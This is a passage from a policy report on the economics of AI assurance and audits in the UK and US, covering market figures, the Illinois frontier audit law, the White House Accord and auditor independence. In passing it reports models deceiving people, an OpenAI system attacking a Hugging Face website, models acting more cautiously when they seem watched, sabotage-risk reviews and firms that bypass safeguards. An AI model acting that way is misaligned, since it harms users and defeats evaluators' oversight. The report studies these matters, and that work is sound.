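| Specialist assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, such as consultancies | 182 | 35% |
| Companies that use AI and have in-house assurance teams | 33 | 6% |

The specialists produced only £0.36 billion of the total, and the rest came from companies whose main business is something else. Developers are the largest group, probably because they have the best access to the models, but a developer that checks its own products is not a third party. Members of the public in the focus groups said they would not trust assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone. The independent industry that might sell audits abroad is therefore much smaller than £1 billion.

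Some of the figures look odd. Specialists and developers account for 96 percent of the jobs, leaving about 500 for the other 215 firms, or just over two each. That seems low when large accountancy firms have whole teams testing AI. The specialists' average GVA is £4.3 million, which implies about 53 employees each at the study's average of £80,000 per job, yet most specialists are small or very small. Unless the estimate is too high, a few larger companies must produce much of the total.

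The job figure also seems high compared with the whole AI sector, which employed 86,139 people in 2024 according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. The two studies covered different sets of firms, but one in seven AI workers is a surprisingly large share for assurance. The count probably includes developers' staff who spend only part of their time on testing.

An earlier government study had found 17 specialist companies in 2023, so the number appears to have grown fivefold. Some of that growth may reflect a more thorough search. There is no later estimate, and in September 2026 techUK's *One year on* (2026) still used the 2024 figure.

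DSIT also found that the British market was larger relative to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. This is the best evidence that an assurance sector can do well without an AI law. But the EU AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2024, so the comparison could not show how much a strict law adds. Britain's large financial and professional services industries may explain much of its lead.

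### Missing export figures

The study contains no figures for exports or for foreign suppliers' share of the home market. In 2025 the UK government cited the same research as finding 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, without reconciling this with the 524. If the other 363 are British offices of foreign companies, foreign suppliers outnumber domestic ones. The smaller figure might instead reflect a narrower definition of assurance.

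Broader trade statistics are of very little help in measuring assurance exports. The Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* reports that British exports of software licensing and computer services have more than doubled since 2018 and grew by 33 percent between 2022 and 2023, compared with 13 percent for other services. But those categories also include products such as games and banking software, and assurance is too small to affect the totals much. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out how the agency will compile a separate account of AI in the economy.

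The evidence that foreign rules create work for British firms is therefore mostly anecdotal. Trustora Digital, for example, helps AI providers comply with the EU AI Act. Some of the income from such work would not count as exports even in perfect statistics. If a Manchester company hires a London adviser so that it can sell software in France, EU law has created the demand, but the sale of the advice is domestic.

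### Why the forecasts for 2035 differ

DSIT's 2024 report put the sector's potential GVA at £6.53 billion in 2035. The government's 2025 roadmap raised this to £18.8 billion. Both start from the same £1.01 billion:

value in 2035 = £1.01 billion × (1 + annual growth)¹¹

The lower figure requires growth of about 18.5 percent a year and the higher one about 30.5 percent. Frontier Economics obtained £6.53 billion by assuming that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present barriers remained. In the foreword to the 2024 report, the minister said the sector could exceed this figure "if action is taken", which makes a continuation of the trend sound like a result of policy.

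DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) projects that the UK market could reach "over" £18.8 billion if the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed. The reasoning is that companies that use more AI will buy more checks on it. The roadmap doesn't include the calculation or specify how much AI use would have to increase. On the day it was published, the minister told Parliament that the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum.

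DSIT values the mature British market for cybersecurity assurance at nearly £4 billion. AI assurance would have to grow to almost five times that size within about a decade. The 2024 report supported its optimistic outlook with a prediction that the British AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, over 30 times the AI sector's 2024 revenue of about £23.9 billion. The £6.53 billion forecast at least has a clear method, although five years of growth in a very young market is a weak guide to the next eleven. Neither forecast separates foreign customers from domestic ones.

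### The 2025 roadmap

In September 2025 the government set out how it would improve the quality of independent assurance. It had considered certifying practitioners, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with practitioners and build a recognised profession.

The government had practical reasons for this order. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance work is often customised, and certifying a method before experts agree on best practice could suggest a consensus that does not exist. The government also thought the market too young for accreditation.

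The UK government chose to start with professional certification and postponed process certification and accreditation, the two measures most likely to help firms sell abroad. It had expected both to help firms reach foreign markets but listed no such benefit for professional certification, and foreign regulators have little reason to care whether an auditor belongs to a British register.

Under the plan, a consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a framework of the skills needed for assurance work, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund would pay for new ways to test highly capable systems. According to the OECD, the fund would support research, pilot projects and prototypes, with a focus on the eight industries that the government's industrial strategy favours.

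The government also listed four barriers to the market's growth:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. The government cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Assessors need a mixture of machine learning, law and governance. The Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.
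- **Access to information.** Clients may refuse to share training data or other confidential material, and some do not keep good records of their systems.
- **Innovation.** Developers and assessors have few places to work together on new test methods, and the market gives them little incentive to invest.

All four concern supply, but the 2024 research had also found a problem with demand that better-trained auditors would not solve. Many companies did not understand the risks of AI or what assurance could do about them. Almost every business leader in the survey knew of risk assessments, but only 62 percent were familiar with bias audits and 35 percent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

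### Progress since the roadmap

The fund has moved slowly. The government said it would open for applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". No award to an assurance company appears to have become public by early December.

Most of the £11 million fund may have gone to a public laboratory. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* also describes it as part of the fund. The contract, published in DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it without competition, on the grounds that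 no other supplier was technically suitable. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £0.5 million is left, although the centre may pass some of its money on, as NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions future funding opportunities.

The centre's contractual targets are modest. Each year it must produce at least three research outputs, hold at least three events, and run a few training sessions and joint projects. None of the targets concerns sales, exports or the number of companies that adopt its methods. The centre was still choosing its priorities in the autumn, and held a call for evidence until 9 October to decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

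The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. No specialist assurance company is a founding member, but firms can contribute through an advisory group that techUK runs. BCS's *AI assurance* sets out the first year's work, which includes recommendations on matching British professional standards with those of the EU and the United States. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism to get professional certification. As of September, the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body.

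Andy Burnham's government, which took office in 2026, has kept the policy. Kanishka Narayan, who had announced both the centre and the consortium, was still AI minister after the July reshuffle (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*). But the new government is spending far more on companies that build AI than on assurance. In August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced support for start-ups. In December, two companies won the first contracts under a £180 million procurement scheme, about 16 times the size of the assurance fund, with a second round due to open on 7 December (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

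### Can industrial policy replace a mandate?

Supporters of the British approach can argue that companies already have reasons to buy assurance. Investors and insurers ask for evidence, and most buyers in the 2024 research wanted to protect their reputations. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, attributed the growth in demand to the wider use of AI and the need for good governance. On this view, buyers hold back mainly because they can't judge what they are getting. Professional standards, reliable measurements and better access to information would fix that and increase sales without a law.

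This is a plausible account of part of the market. Frontier Economics identified four reasons why the market was below its potential, and the government's plan addresses two of them fairly directly: buyers know less than sellers about quality, and firms find it hard to coordinate on common standards. The other two are uncertainty about the AI market and the fact that assurance benefits people who do not pay for it. When a bank has its lending software audited, rejected applicants gain from a fairer system, but only the bank pays. A subsidy or a legal duty would address this problem, but a register of qualified auditors does not.

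Although Britain has no AI law, much of its demand for AI assurance depends on other laws. The specialist firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where regulators have long required companies to document and test what they do. The EU AI Act and New York's audit law add demand from abroad. Britain is therefore a poor example of a country without mandates, and some British firms will probably lose work too because the EU has postponed its Act's duties.

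Unclear rules may do more harm than missing ones. In the 2024 survey, 43 percent of firms said they had only a limited understanding of British and foreign approaches to regulation. Unclear regulatory guidance also limits the market in defence and security, according to techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a summary of research by a team that included Imperial College London. The government is the main buyer in that field and could clarify the guidance without legislation.

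In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, proposed £10 million of seed funding, £50 million in prizes and similar rewards, and a three-year path to mandatory assurance standards, coordinated with the EU and the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts more emphasis on market forces, but it also suggested subsidies to encourage companies to use certification schemes, as Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reported.

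Public purchasing falls between a subsidy and a mandate. In 2024 DSIT hoped to build a self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into government procurement, but a supplier assessing itself creates no work for auditors. Denmark subsidised only turbines that its test station had approved. The British government could similarly require an independent assessment of any AI system it buys under the £180 million scheme. This would give assurance firms paying customers without a general AI law.

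## Frontier-model audits in the United States

Until 2026 no American law required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to hire outside auditors, but non-profits and security firms were testing such models anyway. In July 2026 Illinois passed the country's first law requiring annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028. The evaluators' early growth was therefore not the result of an American mandate.

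### Evaluators that grew without a mandate

The specialist evaluators are few and small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier systems. METR, a Californian non-profit, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Most evaluators concentrate on one kind of risk or method. Apollo tests whether models deceive people, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings as well as their outputs. Others, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, try to bypass models' safeguards.

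The evaluators get their money from philanthropists and from the developers themselves. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). An evaluator funded entirely by donations has no paying customers at home or abroad, so its growth is little evidence of whether anyone would buy its services.

Commercial firms come closer to an industry than the specialists do, because they can sell to any business that uses AI, while the specialists depend on a handful of developers. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive describes a new joint product from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, an insurance start-up. It combines SOC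 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter.

Nobody seems to have counted how many American evaluators work for foreign developers, but the number is probably very small, mainly because most of the developers that want their services are American. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral used them less consistently. They knew of no case in which a third party had tested a Chinese model before its release. Chinese law restricts the transfer of some data abroad, and American rules can block deals that give China access to AI technology.

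More of the cross-border work involves foreign evaluators testing American models. Apollo, based in London, tests OpenAI's models, and Irregular, a security start-up that began in Israel, also evaluates American models. Neither Britain nor Israel required audits of frontier models. The British government's AI Security Institute tests American models too, but British taxpayers fund it, as Danish taxpayers funded some of Risø's work abroad.

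### Do evaluators follow the developers?

Several facts suggest that evaluators settle near the companies they test, in which case a strict rule elsewhere will not move them. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom, where the developers most open to outside testing also have their main offices. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and Curi reports that companies and safety officials regard the research community as small and close-knit.

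But being close to developers is not enough. China has many frontier developers and hardly any independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the Forum's geography reflects a lack of third-party testing elsewhere more than a lack of political support for it. Evaluators also don't all need to be near developers. RAND is headquartered near Los Angeles, and the Forum's members include a group at Princeton University, across the country from most developers. Much of their testing takes place over the internet, through the same interface ordinary customers use.

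Developers' willingness to give outsiders access, donors' money and a supply of researchers probably explain the pattern better than distance or law. The EU's code of practice, which calls for signatories to use external evaluators, may have added some demand since 2025, but most of the leading evaluators were already operating by then.

Location could become more important because evaluators increasingly want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system attacked a website where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. A foreign evaluator could do this only by sending staff or opening an office near the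 developer, as TÜV Rheinland did when it followed solar factories to China. The evaluator's owners might still profit, but many of the jobs would be in California.

### The rules of 2026

American governments adopted several measures in 2026, but only the Illinois law obliges developers to buy an audit.

| Measure | What it does | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual independent audit from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
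| California SB 813 | Sets up a state framework for independent verifiers | Nobody; developers may use it |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors | Auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing for AI auditors | A state commission |
| Federal executive order of 2 June | Sets up government review of models before release | Nobody; developers may take part |
| White House Accord of 29 September | Promises internal controls and external audits | Nobody; six companies signed |

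The Illinois audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. That computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any important deviations and assesses its internal controls.

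This audit checks a company's conduct. The auditor does not have to retest the model, and developers set many of the risk thresholds in their plans themselves, so an auditor could approve a company that had faithfully followed a weak plan. Brundage and colleagues, writing before the Illinois law passed, saw this as a general problem, because existing laws mostly required companies to have safety policies without saying how good the policies had to be.

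According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have proven competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

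The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Partnerships between the two seem the obvious solution, and some of their work may begin before 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit first.

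The penalties are low. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold, and later ones cost up to $3 million each. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated that a moderately thorough frontier audit would cost $1 million or more, so skipping one year's audit could be cheaper than paying for it. Developers are still much less likely to ignore this law than employers were to ignore New York City's rule on hiring audits, because only a few companies cross the thresholds, computing power and revenue are fairly easy to establish, and the state attorney general will notice if a report does not arrive.

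The law also covers foreign companies that meet the thresholds and develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. If a Chinese developer hired an American auditor to comply, the fee would count as a US export. But the auditor qualifications that Latham & Watkins list concern competence and financial ties, not location, so a British firm could probably win the work too. Illinois has no particular advantage in attracting this work, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters there and most of the likely auditors are elsewhere.

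Investors cannot yet be sure that Illinois's mandate will survive until 2028. Levi and colleagues note that the state passed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. The law also lets Illinois accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal rules instead. So auditors that hire early face some of the same risk as assessors who prepared for the EU's original deadline.

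### Registries without customers

California's two laws deal with the supply of auditors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for independent verification organisations, including their expertise, methods and independence, and to gather advice on safety standards. The framework is voluntary and takes effect in January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405, by contrast, bars anyone not on the state's registry from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

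The registry could help buyers find reputable firms, and foreign customers might come to treat it as a mark of quality. But it adds a cost for every auditor, including small ones, without adding customers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits would be required or expected. OpenAI welcomed the laws but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

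Virginia has only asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how the state could license auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition thinks licensing could make Virginia, with its many government technology contractors, a good place for new verification companies. This is similar to the argument that strict national rules could create exportable industries, but with other states as the export markets. A licence would help companies sell in those states only if customers there valued it, and Illinois and California don't have to accept Virginia's judgement of an auditor.

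### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the Accord's terms similarly.

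Desai's main objection is that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls might later assess them. Desai's company sells accredited assurance and would gain from a stricter definition, but she is right that the Accord lacks one.

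On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods that limit staff moves between assessors and developers. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

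In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilots fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord but not Altman's pledge. He also praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

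The pilots are fair evidence that public pressure can create work for evaluators without a law. A six-week pilot does not amount to a market, though, and a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when public attention moves on. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry organisation to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Depending on its design, such a body might hire today's evaluators or replace them.

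### Government testing

The federal government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Under agreements dating from the Biden administration, CAISI tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. In May 2026 the government announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, renegotiated from earlier deals, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this review with the reporting duty that Trump revoked on his first day in office.

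Government tests could replace private ones, since customers may see little need for another evaluation if a developer can show that federal experts have examined its model. Public institutes also compete with private evaluators for the same few specialists.

Government testing and private auditing have so far grown together. OpenAI and Anthropic worked most closely with both government and private testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, in London, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Apollo grew up in the same city. Government testers examine particular models, often for dangers to national security, and usually publish little, while an Illinois-style audit examines how a company manages risk and has a public summary.

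Brundage and colleagues recommend making this division of work permanent. They doubt that governments can adapt quickly to new models or pay enough to keep the necessary experts, so they want private auditors to do most of the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence. They also propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, which would make the state a customer rather than a possible competitor.

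### How thorough an audit should be

Buyers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, with costs they call very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
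|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mostly the company's statements, plus a few weeks or months of tests | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Mostly evidence the auditor gathers over several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Continuous access to almost everything over several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception, including hardware inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

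They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the most advanced developers. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage users' work was an early example of the first level. The fourth level, which is very different from ordinary auditing, would suit an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would want proof that the other was not hiding a model.

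Even with better access, evaluators will face the difficulty of designing good tests, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses. In one example Krywko describes, Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and gave more cautious answers when the user seemed to be an AI company employee. An evaluator testing from inside a developer's offices might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

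### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently decide which outside assessors to admit, what they may see and often what they may publish. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Time to fix a security flaw is reasonable, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

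Personal ties add to the pressure. One of the lead outside investigators in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the inquiry had ended. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers, which could favour contractors such as Booz Allen. Embedding evaluators might worsen the problem. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which assessors come to share the outlook of the people they work beside.

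The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers access, independence and conflicts of interest. It bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose financial ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not clearly forbid control by one, and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His blog posts are polemical, and strict rules on past employment would disqualify many qualified people. His point about donors is harder to dismiss, because philanthropy is the main alternative to developers' money.

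Brundage and colleagues accept much of this criticism, although many of them work for evaluators that would benefit from more auditing. They want to bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, and to require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and those companies. An oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Congress created that board after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so Arthur Andersen risked losing a great deal of income if it audited strictly.

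They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company. Insurers could pay them, or regulators could do so from a fund financed by an industry levy, much as a central fund paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The law Illinois passed six months later kept the usual arrangement, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

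A proposed limit on the share of fees an auditor can get from one client would push auditors to look for customers abroad. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor with five frontier developers as equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent, and there may not be that many American developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors also work for other kinds of AI company. Foreign clients would also solve the problem if their governments let American auditors in.

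## Conditions under which strict rules produced exports

Strict rules have seldom created an export industry in the country that wrote them. Denmark comes closest, but it exported wind turbines rather than turbine testing services. The table compares Denmark with the other cases and includes China's compulsory safety assessment of generative AI services.

| Case | Strictness | Outside assessor required? | Enforcement | Did other countries follow? | Who won the work | Regulated activity |
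|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish turbine approval | Mild at first | Yes, a state test station | Steady | Yes, partly on Danish lines | Danish turbine makers; foreign-owned certifiers | Grew and exported |
| German solar payments | A subsidy with few duties | In practice, for product certificates | Steady payments | Many paid subsidies too | Chinese panel makers; German testers | Installation boomed, most panel makers failed |
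| Exhaust limits and test equipment | High | Not in the US | Firm in the US, weak in Europe | Yes | Horiba (Japan), AVL (Austria) | Continued worldwide |
| EU car approvals | High on paper | Yes | Weak until after 2015 | Valid across the EU by law | Assessors the car makers chose | Continued, with illegal pollution |
| Carbon credits (CDM) | High on paper | Yes | Uneven | One treaty covered everyone | European verifiers, later Chinese and Indian ones | Boomed, then collapsed |
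| GDPR | High | Rarely | Uneven | Yes, widely | Mostly American software firms; local advisers | Fewer new apps, little proof of relocation |
| New York hiring audits | Low in practice | Yes | Almost none | Hardly | British and out-of-town American firms | Some employers dropped the tools |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | High, but postponed | For a minority of systems | Not yet begun | Partly, without the audits | Nobody yet | Some late launches, cause unclear |
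| UK, no general AI law | Low | No | By sector regulators | Not applicable | 84 specialist firms, exports unknown | Continued |
| Illinois frontier audits | Moderate | Yes, from 2028 | Not yet begun | Not yet | Nobody yet | Continued |
| Chinese generative AI filing | High | The state tests, partly through contractors | Firm | Little sign of it | Chinese contractors | Grew fast |

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of eight possible conditions, especially as four of the cases depend on EU law and two of the rules have not taken effect. The sample also favours successes, because researchers have studied Danish turbines for decades but written little about approval schemes that failed. The choice of date matters too. Carbon verifiers looked like a European success in 2009, but the two largest had left the market by 2014.

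Subsidies make it hardest to isolate the effect of strict rules. Denmark and Germany paid people to buy the technology, and even China combines its rule with payments. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. When a government both requires something and pays for it, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from the requirement. The cases are enough to rule out some simple claims, but not to measure how much each condition matters.

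### Demand for assessment at home and abroad

All the large exporters had foreign demand, though copied laws did not always create it. As exhaust limits spread from country to country, Horiba and AVL sold equipment in each one. Californians bought Danish turbines because of tax credits at home, and a single treaty created the market for carbon verifiers. German testers earned money from Chinese panel makers that wanted to sell in Europe, so a large home market can sometimes replace foreign rules. Copied laws are not enough on their own, since other countries copied the GDPR but an American firm, OneTrust, did better than any European rival.

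AI rules are spreading, but most do not provide for independent auditors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that let companies choose between the two. Auditors could therefore seek work abroad under fewer than a quarter of the provisions.

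Other kinds of firm can also fill some of the openings. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants financial institutions' AI suppliers to have a yearly cybersecurity review by a qualified outsider, which an ordinary security firm can do. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what its user could already do, appear only in the EU's code of practice and a 2024 document from Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators who specialise in such tests get few customers through legal requirements.

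Compulsory outside assessment mainly helps assessors. It kept carbon verifiers and European car-approval bodies busy, while the GDPR, which mostly did not require it, created work for programmers and lawyers. Makers of measuring tools can find customers without such a requirement. American car makers tested their own models but needed analysers to do so, and companies that assess themselves under the AI Act may likewise buy testing software. New York is an exception because it made audits compulsory and hardly anyone bought one. Britain is also an exception because its assessors found work without a general law, although its financial and medical regulators create some of the demand that such a law would.

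Enforcement mattered less where a company could not proceed without a certificate, so carbon verifiers had customers even when the penalties for bad work were mild. New York's auditors, by contrast, depended on the city to find employers that had skipped the audit. Illinois will have only a few developers to monitor.

Demand also has to last. The end of California's tax credits, the fall in carbon prices and the postponement of the AI Act all left suppliers with too few customers to keep their staff busy. Danish turbine makers survived the end of the California credits partly because sales in Denmark were still growing.

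### How strict a rule should be

In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a research review for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Zach Meyers and Alexandre de Streel describe an inverted-U relationship between the strictness of rules and innovation. A lax rule costs companies money without giving them enough reason to change, which a stricter rule provides. Beyond some point, the costs outweigh the gains from innovation or companies leave the market. That point is harder to find for digital rules than for environmental ones, because regulators can count tonnes of carbon but have no similar unit for privacy or fundamental rights. Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators supported or contributed to the project, so its sponsors had interests on both sides.

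The curve describes the regulated companies. Their assessors may keep earning more after innovation starts to fall, because complicated rules take more billable hours, at least until clients leave. A government that judged its AI law by the size of its audit industry could therefore make the law too strict for everyone else.

Meyers and de Streel also recommend that rules set what a company must achieve and let it choose how. This suits innovators better than detailed instructions do, but it makes assurance harder to export. The EPA's exact test procedure helped Horiba to export, though it also made cheating easier. If every developer can prove safety in its own way, auditors will do more custom work and have less of a standard product to sell.

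### Who wins the work

Hard-to-copy know-how explains how long a lead lasted better than how it began. Danish turbine makers kept their lead for fifteen or twenty years, while Chinese solar firms could buy the machines they needed. New York's impact ratio is simple arithmetic and easy to copy. Carbon verification took more skill, but most of the remaining verifiers are now Chinese or Indian. Horiba doesn't fit a simple rule about know-how, because it bought an American patent and then outsold the Americans.

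Meyers and de Streel put more weight on what a country's firms could do before the rule was introduced. Nokia and Ericsson helped develop GSM, the mobile-phone standard, during the 1980s, and became world leaders in network equipment after the EU made GSM compulsory. The United States let several standards compete, which left its suppliers without the same scale. Strict chemical rules arguably also helped European producers, by favouring quality over price. American firms had the advantage in privacy technology, which Meyers and de Streel attribute largely to investors who accept high risks and labour laws that make it cheaper to end a failed project. By this reasoning, the EU's code for general-purpose models will mostly benefit the evaluators already established in California and London.

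Assessors also need a foreign authority to accept their reports. Equipment makers don't, since a regulator can check an analyser's readings. The CDM's board accepted accredited verifiers from any country, so a few firms could work around the world. New York accepted any independent auditor, and a British firm shared first place. The AI Act's preference for notified bodies based in the EU may make other countries less open to European assessors. Recognition can also go wrong, as when it let car makers choose a lenient approval authority in the EU.

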